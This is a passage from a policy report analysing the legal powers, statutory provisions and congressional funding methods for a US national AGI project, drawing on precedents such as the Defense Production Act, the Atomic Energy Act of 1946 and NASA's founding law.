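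The DPA still contained its requisition power at the time, but the government had not met the conditions for using it. Its lawyers said the procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. A president facing a fast takeoff might be tempted to make the same argument about Congress.

Later courts have relied most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson thought that the president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject:

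| What Congress has done | The president's power | Likely examples in an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its strongest | Priority orders for existing models, voluntary agreements |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | Federal guidelines for sharing research between labs |
| Opposed it, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | Seizing a lab whose owners refuse to sell |

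The right-hand column is a rough guide, since no court has ruled on these examples. An order merging the labs would combine several actions, and a court might uphold some and strike down others. Government lawyers would try to fit as much as possible under the DPA, because a president who acts under it is at the top of Jackson's scale, as Hot Air's *Presidential power is limited but vast* (2020) points out. This works well for priority orders and reasonably well for temporary use of data centers, but less well for taking over a company, which is different from allocating its services.

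The Act's history weakens the president's case for ordering a transfer of ownership. Congress had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labor disputes in 1947, and several justices in *Youngstown* treated this as evidence that Truman was acting against its wishes. Opponents of a merger order could make the same argument about 1953, when Congress let the requisition title lapse a year after the ruling. The government could answer that letting a power expire is different from forbidding it, and that no one in 1953 was thinking about AI. Even if courts accepted this, the order would fall in the zone of twilight, which is a risky basis for taking companies of this size.

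The president has some narrower seizure powers under other laws. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the government take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but only if the orders are for goods whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. A general-purpose AI model would not easily fit that description.

The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that some coercive action on AI would differ from Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Its reasons are that AI companies, unlike steel companies, may be developing a threat to the state itself, and that an order that gathers intelligence and leaves ownership in private hands does not take property. This is a fair argument for inspecting labs, but it does little to justify merging them, because it depends on the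 owners keeping their companies.

### Is a new statute necessary?

One argument that the president already has enough power is that he rarely needs to seize anything. He can offer contracts, arrange a voluntary agreement with antitrust protection, give the project priority for chips and delay the models of labs that stay out. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as already on a path of "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control without taking full ownership. The threat of legal action can also be enough. Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work while Anthropic held out.

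Recent equity deals support this view. The administration acquired a stake in the chipmaker Intel with money from the 2022 CHIPS Act, and made a government stake in U.S. Steel a condition of allowing its foreign takeover. Unlike the owners Truman acted against, these companies formally consented, although Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that some may have done so under duress. Congress may narrow this route. In June 2026, a Senate defense panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's equity investments, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

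The opposing argument is that these methods can start a project but cannot sustain it, because Congress still has to appropriate the money. The AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* makes this point about a July 2025 order that told the commerce secretary to support data centers financially. Congress can attach conditions to the money or refuse to provide it. The Intel deal also depended on money that Congress had appropriated in the CHIPS Act three years earlier.

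Executive action is also easy to undo. Biden's reporting rules for AI companies ended when Trump revoked the order that created them, and Trump's successor could cancel a project created by order as early as January 2029. A lab that joined voluntarily might leave when a competitor pulled ahead or when the administration changed its terms. The president also has no general power to stop companies from training models outside the project.

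The argument for acting without a statute is strongest for a contract program in its first year, plausible but legally risky for a temporary pooling of compute, and weak for nationalization. An administration that used its existing powers well could give Congress some time by starting on security rules, contracts and chip orders while members were still drafting a bill. Using those powers badly could lead to months of delay in court and lose the administration the votes it needed for the statute.

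### What only Congress can give

- Enough new money to run the project for years, with authority to commit it in advance.
- A general power to acquire a lab, its model weights or its data centers without the owners' consent, and the money to compensate them.
- The power to merge labs that refuse to merge and to keep them in the project afterwards.
- A lasting ban on training frontier models outside the project.
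- A permanent agency that the next president cannot abolish by executive order.
- An extension of the DPA's priority, allocation and financing powers beyond 11 December 2026.

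## What the authorizing statute would have to say

A statute for a national AGI project would need about ten provisions, and Congress has written versions of most of them before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* took over the wartime bomb project and gave the government a monopoly on bomb material. The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* created NASA around existing laboratories and outside contractors. The 1946 law is the closer model for nationalizing the labs, and the 1958 law for a contract program.

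| Provision | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A body to run the project | Several departments claim it, and none can make a final decision |
| Power to acquire or direct compute, model weights and staff | Any lab can refuse to join |
| An antitrust exemption | Labs that merge or share research risk lawsuits |
| A rule on training runs outside the project | A lab that stays out can build AGI first |
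| Classification and security clearances | Methods leak, or researchers wait months to start work |
| Hiring and pay outside civil-service limits | Researchers choose private employers |
| Flexible contracting authority | Bidding rules delay every large purchase |
| Definitions and compute thresholds | Companies cannot tell whether the law covers them |
| Rules on who may use the AI | Control falls to whoever has access |
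| A sunset clause | Emergency powers outlast the emergency |

### The body in charge

In 1946, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission of five full-time members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A general manager handled daily business. A committee of Army and Navy representatives advised on military matters, and the secretary of either department could take a disagreement to the president. An earlier bill had stalled in the Senate because some of its provisions seemed to give the military indirect control, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A dispute over whether the Pentagon should run an AGI project could stall a bill too.

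NASA has a single administrator, whom the president appoints from civilian life. Congress left weapons and military operations with the Defense Department and let the president decide whether NASA or the Defense Department should handle an activity that both claimed. This division would be hard to copy for AI, because the same model can design a drug and plan a cyberattack. Congress could assign different uses of the model to different departments, but one body would still have to train it.

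A single administrator would suit a fast takeoff better than a commission, which cannot act until the Senate has confirmed enough members for a quorum and those members agree. A new commission would be more independent of the president, but it might not be by much, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect commissioners from dismissal.

An office in an existing department could open sooner because it would already have staff, buildings and a budget. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) favors the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists. Most of those in energy, defense and security doubted that the government could run frontier AI research day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore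 have the department supervise while companies build the AI. The Defense Department is the other candidate. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would put an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under that department's AI office, though the initiative would study and prepare for AGI rather than build it.

A government corporation, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, could own data centers, sell AI services and keep the revenue. This would suit a project that expected to earn money from its models. It would also give the project a reason to release them early.

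### Compute, model weights and staff

The strongest provision of the 1946 law gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, "now or hereafter produced". Sixty days after the law took effect, possessing any of it without permission became a crime. The commission also became the only owner of plants that could produce such material in quantity, although contractors could run them. It could also requisition uranium ore and patents. Owners were entitled to compensation.

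Few private owners lost much, because the government had paid for the bomb project and already held its plants, weapons and stockpiles. Most of the property passed from the Army to the commission. In AI, by contrast, the principal actors, intellectual property and investment are all private, as Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. Under a clause copied from 1946, the government would take the main assets of some of the country's most valuable companies.

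The copied clause would work best for compute, because chips are physical objects, sit in large, visible buildings and come from very few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) found that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

Model weights are harder to seize than plutonium. If the government takes a kilogram of plutonium, the owner no longer has it, but a lab that hands over a file of weights may still have backups and copies on rented servers. The statute would have to require the lab to list every copy, then delete each one or place it under guard. This would come too late for openly released models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) warns that little can stop such a model from spreading and that users can cheaply remove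 its safeguards.

The project would also need the people who know how to train the next model. Congress moved a whole research staff in 1958, when it abolished the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) and transferred its employees, laboratories, money and records to NASA. The change took effect within 90 days. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Aeronautics and Space Act*, called NACA the "nucleus" of the new agency. But NACA's employees already worked for the government. A statute cannot make OpenAI's researchers work for a new employer, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor.

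According to a NASA historical note on the 1958 law, NACA was also too small for the job, so the White House wanted to add rocket engineers from defense programs. Congress gave the president four years to transfer related work from other agencies. After 1958, the House and Senate could together block a transfer within 60 days, without the president's signature. The same transfer power would help an AGI project bring together the government's supercomputers and AI offices. Congress would need another way to check those transfers, because the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

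### Training runs outside the project

If the project is to be the country's only developer of frontier AI, the statute has to restrict frontier development by everyone else. In 1946, Congress banned private plants for producing fissionable material but made an exception for research facilities too small to supply a bomb within a reasonable time. A similar AI rule would cover only training runs large enough to rival the project's own.

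The usual way to draw that line is a compute threshold, a number of calculations above which extra rules apply. Regulators would prefer to measure what a model can do, but as Belfield notes, they often learn this only after training. The amount of compute is known in advance. A common threshold in 2024 was 10^26 operations. Belfield suggests that companies above it first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. To catch undeclared runs, inspectors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for such a run.

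A fixed compute threshold would soon go out of date. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, so a rival could match today's frontier without crossing the threshold. In a takeoff, AI would find better methods faster, and the threshold would go out of date sooner. Congress could set a starting figure and let the project change it. The 1946 law similarly named plutonium and enriched uranium and let the commission add other materials that could sustain a powerful chain reaction.

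Labs would probably challenge the rule as a limit on speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a licensing system could survive even if courts treated AI models as protected speech. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A ban would be riskier, because courts presume that the government may not forbid speech in advance. Drafters might therefore prefer a license requirement, though a court could treat it as a ban if nobody ever received a license.

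Compute and the results of specified capability tests should trigger these powers, because they would be easier to establish than the arrival of AGI. A definition of AGI as ambiguous as the USCC's would invite disputes.

### Secrecy and clearances

The 1946 law created an unusual category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. The commission could exempt anything it judged safe to publish. A physicist's new idea about bomb design was therefore secret from the moment it occurred to them, even if no official had seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

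The statute might classify new training methods as soon as they are discovered. Mark and Scher consider classifying AI research sound policy but expect serious First Amendment problems. They think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which researchers write, read and discuss, but not weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about publishing an encryption program. The courts protected source code that people can read but did not extend that protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher consider weights closer to object code. The ruling does not bind other courts, so the question remains open.

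Even when research is classified, the government has to persuade a judge that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm before it can stop a newspaper or a scientist from publishing it. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A newspaper then published similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on born secrecy, the rule that some information is classified from the moment it is created. Judges in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The government has much less evidence about dangerous AI, though the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides some.

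An even bigger difference is how widely the knowledge has spread. In 1946, most of what Americans knew about building a bomb was inside a project that the Army had guarded for years. Today, thousands of people at rival companies and universities around the world know how to train large models, and many of the methods are public. A secrecy rule would mainly protect discoveries that people working on the project made after the law passed.

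That could still be valuable, because a single secret can slow a rival even when most of the science is known. Mark and Scher write that physicists, led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers before the Manhattan Project existed. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of.

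The statute would also have to specify who may see the project's secrets. The 1946 rules required an FBI investigation of each person's character, associations and loyalty, but let Manhattan Project staff who were already cleared keep working until the FBI finished. Most frontier researchers would start without a clearance. Harris and Harris consider the government's process far too slow and recommend private background checks instead. They also report that a large share of researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. Excluding them might cripple the project, but admitting them would increase the risk of espionage. Congress can make exceptions for foreigners, as it did in NASA's 1958 law, which let the agency hire them after security checks.

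### Hiring, contracts and antitrust

The defense think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies. Federal hiring rules make it hard to recruit from them. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes this difficulty to rigid candidate rankings and interview quotas. Congress has let some agencies skip parts of this process through "direct-hire authority", which speeds up hiring but doesn't raise salaries.

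The Atomic Energy Commission could ignore the civil-service laws on hiring and pay whenever it thought this necessary. Congress was stricter with NASA, which could fill only 260 posts outside those laws. Most of these posts could pay up to $19,000 a year, and ten could pay up to $21,000, just below the administrator's $22,500. A cap tied to officials' salaries would not work for AI, because leading researchers can earn many times what a cabinet secretary does. The simplest solution is to leave most researchers on the companies' payrolls. Those who join the government may own shares in a lab whose value depends on their decisions, so the statute would have to say whether they must sell them.

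Both older laws would be good models for contracting. The 1946 law let the commission buy without advertising for bids and pay in advance. The 1958 law let NASA enter into "other transactions" on whatever terms it considered appropriate, and agencies still use such agreements to avoid most procurement rules. Under those rules, a losing bidder's protest to the Government Accountability Office can delay a contract for up to 100 days, nearly as long as the last stage of the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

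Contractors would also want to know who owns what they invent. Under the 1958 law, inventions made under a NASA contract belonged to the government unless the administrator waived its rights. A lab whose value lies in its methods would probably refuse those terms or demand a very high price. The statute could let companies keep what they had already developed and give the government rights to what the project adds, but the two would be hard to separate in a single trained model.

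The 1946 law is a poor model for the antitrust provisions, because Congress told the commission to refuse licenses that would encourage monopoly, and a national AGI project would be a monopoly by design. The Defense Production Act already protects companies that join voluntary agreements, but a statute for a full merger would have to exempt the merger itself and block suits under state law. The exemption should also end when the project does, with a plan for splitting up the merged lab. Otherwise the lab could return to the market with no serious competitors.

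### Who may use the AI

In 1946, Congress regulated who could make and hold atomic weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission needed the president's consent at least once a year to produce them, and the president could order it to give them to the armed forces. But the law set no rules for their use, as the President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes. Today the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, sees a similar concentration of power at AI companies, whose heads decide on their own when to release a model. A national project could give that decision to the federal government and still leave it with one person.

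Rules for AI would have to cover far more decisions than rules for nuclear weapons. Harris and Harris observe that a nuclear operator has few choices beyond where to aim and whether to launch, while someone using an AI can type almost any instruction. They want lawmakers to settle in advance which instructions need several people's approval, who checks them, and how to remove a compromised leader. They also recommend whistleblower protections and direct contact between overseers and researchers. They accept that such checks slow the work, but argue that nobody can add them once a small group controls a superintelligence.

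*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to forbid a larger training run or the use of a new model inside the project. The project would have checkpoints before and after the main stage of training, before it used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

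Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people and finally from the board. The president could order a halt too. Congress would also strengthen protections for staff who speak up. To be protected under current law, contractors must report a "substantial and specific danger", but AI risks are often too uncertain to meet that test. Under the new law, staff would need only a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

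This plan conflicts with the reason most supporters want a project. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for much more advanced models, and that pauses are therefore likely. A bill that combined the board with the USCC's goal of racing to AGI would have to specify what happens when the board votes no and China appears to be catching up. If the president could overrule the board, its votes would only be advisory.

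The board would also not decide most questions about how the AI is used, because Hastings-Woodhouse limits it to technical safety. Congress would still have to decide whether the president could use the AI for surveillance or military operations without anyone else's approval. With a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, this may be the hardest provision to negotiate.

### An end date

The 1946 law had no expiry date, though Congress expected to revise it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* replaced the entire text but kept the legal category of restricted data, which still exists today, so a secrecy power created for an AGI project could also last for decades.

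A sunset clause would force Congress to vote again, but a lab ordered to hand over its data centers might delay in court until the law expired. Renewal could also come late, as it has for the Defense Production Act. Congress could reduce these risks by letting only the compulsory powers expire after two or three years and keeping the security duties in force. It would also need to specify who gets the chips and weights afterwards. Companies could take back their buildings, but their researchers would still know what they had learned from one another.

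### The case for a looser partnership

Some writers think Congress shouldn't centralize development at all. An article in Lawfare argues that a secret, militarized project would concentrate power, feed public suspicion of AI and commit the United States to competing at building huge infrastructure, which China excels at. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* prefers the model of the Covid-19 vaccine program, which paid several competing companies. In the Manhattan and Apollo projects, by contrast, the government planned and coordinated the work itself.

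*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a 2026 student essay by Benson Pham in the Hamiltonian Journal, proposes a concrete version of the looser design. Congress would charter a "National AGI Consortium" with a private-sector majority on its board. Companies would match federal funding, independent auditors would check the accounts, and Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. The consortium would arrange energy permits and shared computing, and pay for research that no single company wants to fund, such as safety tests. It could not build its own AGI products.

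Pham's main precedent is SEMATECH, a research consortium that Congress supported when American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan in the 1980s. Fourteen companies paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and the Defense Department paid the rest. The companies set the research agenda, and the consortium could not sell chips. American firms regained the lead by the early 1990s, and SEMATECH's board declined further federal money after fiscal 1996. Pham gives the consortium much of the credit for the recovery, but other causes, including a 1986 trade agreement with Japan, make its contribution hard to measure.

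Congress could pass a statute creating a consortium far more easily, because it would not have to authorize seizures, ban outside training or impose secrecy rules on the whole industry. But SEMATECH helped companies with manufacturing problems they all shared, whereas frontier labs are racing to build the same thing first and would have little reason to share their best methods. Pham's consortium would leave them free to keep racing, so it would not be a national AGI project, though it might be a good way to pay for power lines and safety research.

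Belfield suggests a middle course in which the United States and its allies start a pilot project with companies, invest more if it works, and absorb the remaining projects later. This would let governments learn before committing themselves. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build, so the plan is poorly suited to forecasts in which AGI arrives soonest.

### A short statute or a detailed one

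In an emergency, Congress might pass a short statute letting the president take all necessary measures to build AGI safely. Members could agree on it quickly because it would leave the difficult choices to the executive branch. But if the president then ordered a lab to hand over its model weights, the lab would argue that Congress had never clearly approved such a seizure, and under the major questions doctrine it might well win. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Expressly authorizing the president to take model weights would remove most of this argument, though the lab could still raise constitutional claims.

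Technical terms, by contrast, need loose definitions, because a detailed list of benchmarks might be obsolete before the bill became law. But leaving every definition to an agency can also fail. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 law that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. Mark and Scher also fear that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. Congress could avoid this delay by writing a rough definition that applies from the first day and letting the project replace it without waiting for public comments.

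The statute would also have to specify what happens when officials miss a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposed framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models before release. Developers could go ahead if the center didn't finish in time, so the rule would work only if the center had enough staff. A license for outside training runs would have the same problem. If silence meant approval, companies could overwhelm the project with applications, and if it meant refusal, the project could block a rival by doing nothing. One compromise would treat silence as a refusal but give the company a fast court hearing after 30 days.

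Congress should therefore be explicit about powers over companies and people, and flexible about the technology. Drafters could copy the provisions on contracts, hiring and interim clearances almost word for word from existing law, but they would have to write new ones on acquiring labs, stopping outside training and using the finished AI. If time is short, Congress could pass the borrowed provisions first. The project could then begin hiring and signing contracts, but any lab could still refuse to join.

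## How Congress would pay for the project

The USCC asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" but named no sum. One way to estimate it is to take the share of gross domestic product (GDP) spent on the original project in its peak year and apply it to today's GDP. A 2009 Congressional Research Service comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the peak share at 0.4 percent for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the program that landed astronauts on the moon. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) counts all NASA spending at the height of Apollo and gets 0.8 percent.

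US GDP is now about $32 trillion, so 0.4 percent is $128 billion a year and 0.8 percent is $256 billion. The table compares these sums with the nearly $600 billion of AI-related investment projected for the United States this year in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). It also compares them with federal discretionary spending, which Congress sets through appropriations. Discretionary spending is roughly $1.9 trillion a year, about half of it for defense.

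| | Peak share of GDP | Same share today | Compared with US AI investment | Compared with discretionary spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $128 billion | 21% | 7% |
| Apollo alone | 0.4% | $128 billion | 21% | 7% |
| All of NASA during Apollo | 0.8% | $256 billion | 43% | 13% |

The NASA figure may be high. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's fiscal 1966 funding at $4.5 billion, of which Apollo took $3.0 billion. That total would be nearer 0.6 percent of GDP.

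Adjusting for inflation gives much smaller sums than scaling by GDP. The entire Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or roughly $33 billion at today's prices, which is about a quarter of one peak year in the table. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the whole lunar effort at $288 billion in 2019 prices, or $702 billion when scaled as a share of GDP. Neither method estimates the cost of building AGI, but the GDP method is better for judging how hard the request would be to pass, because it measures the share of national income Congress was willing to commit.

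Early estimates of an AGI project's cost may also be far too low, so Congress should expect requests for more money. The Army first expected to spend about $148 million on the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1944, and the final cost was 15 times that.

Private spending has changed the comparison most. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, thought the private sector effectively could not afford an AGI project costing 0.4 percent of GDP, then about $80 billion. Companies now invest more than four times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in AI every year. Congress has considered nothing close to that. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill that never passed, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. The smaller sum in the table is 53 times that annual amount and excludes any compensation for the owners of a nationalized lab.

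### What the money would buy

Berg and Ho wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. In July 2025 they estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and it would come roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. They reached the figure in two ways. One starts from a budget of $244 billion a year, which was 0.8 percent of GDP when they wrote:

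- The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware.
- Chips give 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so the three years together buy as much as 3.99 years at first-year prices (1 + 1.3 + 1.69).
- At 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar, that hardware can perform 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.
- A run of 100 days at 40 percent of full speed gives 5.9 × 10^28 operations. Using less precise arithmetic doubles this to about 1.2 × 10^29.

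The other way is to add up the chips that American companies already own or will probably buy, and assume the project gets nearly all of them. That gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023) and about 3 × 10^29 operations. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could get this power by speeding up gas plants that companies already planned.

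The estimate is out of date in several ways, most obviously in its schedule. It depends on three years of spending by the end of 2027, and Congress has not yet appropriated any money. No real project would turn all of its funding into working chips within a year, but even if this one did so with money that arrived in January 2027, only the last of the three years would count, for a total of about 5 × 10^28 operations (1.69 ÷ 3.99 × 1.2 × 10^29).

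The government's money would also buy a smaller share of the market than Berg and Ho expected. They estimated that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, so a budget of $244 billion would have matched the whole market. The figure of nearly $600 billion for 2026 includes buildings and power, but even if only half of it goes to chips, companies are spending more than this estimate. The Congressional Research Service reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. A project with $128 billion a year might be no larger than the AI budget of one of these companies.

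A large federal order would also push up prices, an effect Berg and Ho left out. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for running AI models was growing much faster than supply in May 2026. But if the investment boom ended in a crash, the government could buy chips and half-finished data centers cheaply.

Berg and Ho's argument for pooling compute has held up better. They thought that putting existing chips under one organization would speed up growth in training compute by about a year, even without much other help. But merging the best-known labs would not be enough, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. The project would also need the cloud companies' chips. Berg and Ho also suggested requisitioning electricity under the Defense Production Act, which no longer includes that power. As private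 investment grows, Congress can achieve less with an appropriation alone, and the project depends more on compulsory powers.

### The ban on spending first and asking later

Officials cannot start buying chips in the hope that Congress will pay for them later. The Antideficiency Act forbids them to spend more than Congress has appropriated, or to sign a contract before it has appropriated the money. A knowing violation is punishable by up to two years in prison, although the government has apparently never prosecuted anyone for it. Another law requires officials to spend each appropriation only on the purpose Congress gave it.

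The ban on promising money that Congress has not provided could constrain an AGI project more than the ban on spending it. Suppose Congress provides $100 billion for one year, and a chipmaker wants a three-year order worth $300 billion before it will build a new factory. The agency cannot sign unless it can cancel the last two years without owing more than it has. It also cannot promise a lab unlimited coverage for damage the lab's models cause while under federal direction, which a careful lab would want.

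Congress can lift these restrictions with one sentence of law, and it has done so before. The National War Agency Appropriation Act of June 1944 let the office that handled relations with Latin America sign $2.5 million of contracts beyond its appropriation, and promise radio station owners compensation for certain damage out of money that Congress had yet to provide. A similar clause for AI would let the project order chips on the day the president signed the law, but Congress would then have little real choice about paying the bill.

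### Six ways to provide the money

All but one of these methods need a new law, which requires a majority in the House and the president's signature. They differ mainly in what they require from the Senate and how long they take.

| Method | Senate votes | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | 60 | 12 to 18 months from an agency's first request | Congress has to repeat it every year |
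| Multiyear or advance appropriation | 60 | As long as the bill that contains it | A later Congress can cancel unspent money |
| Emergency supplemental | 60 | Days to six months | Usually covers one crisis, with no promise of more |
| Mandatory funding through reconciliation | 51 | Six weeks to a year | Strict limits on what else the bill can contain |
| Loans and borrowing | 60, or 51 in reconciliation | Months to assess each loan after the law passes | Someone has to repay |
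| Transfers from existing budgets | None, within limits already in law | Weeks | Too small |

**Annual appropriations** are slow. An agency sends its request to the White House in the autumn, the president sends a budget to Congress in February, and the fiscal year begins the following October. Congress has finished all its regular spending bills by then only four times in almost fifty years, most recently in 1996. If a lab's AI began automating research just after the autumn request, the takeoff would be well under way before the project received any money.

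Multiyear and advance appropriations would suit chip orders better. A multiyear appropriation provides all the money at once and lets the agency commit it over several years. An advance appropriation provides money in this year's law that becomes available in a later year, as Congress does for veterans' medical care. Approving either kind could take 60 votes in the Senate, but the Senate can cancel the money at the president's request by a simple majority. In July 2025 it voted 51–48 to take back $9 billion that Congress had already approved.

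**Emergency supplementals** are extra spending bills outside the annual cycle. Congress can exempt them from its own spending limits by calling the need an emergency, and a takeoff would surely qualify if members believed in it. But Congress can still take months to act. In October 2023, President Biden asked for about $106 billion for Ukraine, Israel and other purposes, which is close to one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. He signed a smaller bill six months later. In a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, six months would be most of the time available.

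**Reconciliation** avoids the filibuster and can supply mandatory funding, which continues without an annual vote. The reconciliation law of July 2025 is a recent precedent on this scale, providing about $150 billion for defense over several years. It also gave NASA money that The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* includes in its projections for the current moon program. From January, Democratic leaders who had reached a deal with Trump could pass such a bill without also needing four Republican senators.

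When the government makes loans, Congress only has to appropriate the expected loss. If budget officials think the government will lose 10 percent of what it lends, a $10 billion appropriation supports $100 billion of loans. This could work for power plants and data centers, which earn rent. It would work badly for a secret project that sells nothing, because the expected loss would be close to the whole loan. A government corporation could also borrow by selling bonds, as the Tennessee Valley Authority does. But Congress caps the TVA's debt at $30 billion, less than a quarter of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

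**Transfers** are the only method that could provide money within weeks. Congress usually lets the Defense Department move several billion dollars a year between accounts, and by custom the department asks the appropriations committees first. Presidents sometimes go further, as Trump did in 2019 when he moved about $6 billion from military accounts to a border wall after Congress refused most of the money he wanted for it. He spent much of the next two years defending the transfer in court. The $5 billion Genesis Mission also draws on existing budgets. Sums like these could pay for guards, security clearances and a few hundred researchers, but $6 billion would last less than three weeks at a spending rate of $128 billion a year.

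Congress has also combined methods. By the Tax Foundation's count, the CHIPS Act provided $79 billion immediately and only authorized another $200 billion. For an urgent AGI project, the most realistic combination would be transfers in the first weeks, followed soon by a supplemental with several years of money. Reconciliation would be the fallback if the supplemental fell short of 60 votes. Waiting for the annual bills makes sense only under slow forecasts such as Erdil's.

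### What stopgaps and shutdowns do to a new program

When Congress misses its October funding deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at existing levels. Established agencies can operate this way for a few months, but a new program has no existing funding to continue, and stopgaps generally forbid agencies to start anything new.

The House cleared the current stopgap, which expires on 11 December, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Congress has not finished the twelve annual bills and will most likely pass another stopgap, Trapnell (2026) writes in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The White House has reportedly suggested 31 March as the new end date, while some Democrats prefer February.

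A stopgap until 31 March would use up almost four months, and Congress has only 5 to 16 months if the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right. But a stopgap can also help, because Congress can add exceptions, known as anomalies, for programs that cannot wait. The White House has already asked for several in the next stopgap, including money for the Golden Dome missile defense system. If congressional leaders wanted to give an AGI project its first few billion dollars, a paragraph in that bill would be the quickest way.

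If Congress passes no funding, agencies without money have to stop all nonessential work. The shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than any before it. According to Trapnell, two more followed in 2026. The first ended on 3 February. The second began on 14 February and affected only the Department of Homeland Security, which had no new funding until 30 April. At least one department was therefore without money for about four of the seven months after 1 October 2025.

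During the October 2025 government shutdown, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, sent home about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400. Its laboratories and plants stayed open for a while because the contractors who run them still had unspent money. An AGI project built on contracts and multiyear funding could probably keep training through a short shutdown too. The law also allows work that protects life or property to continue, which should cover the people guarding model weights. It less clearly covers the federal staff who decide whether a new model is safe to use. Keeping the project's computers running while those staff are at home would be worse than stopping the project completely.

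Officials may also divert unspent money to other uses. During the same shutdown, the Pentagon used about $8 billion of its research funds to pay the troops.

### How Congress paid for the bomb without knowing it

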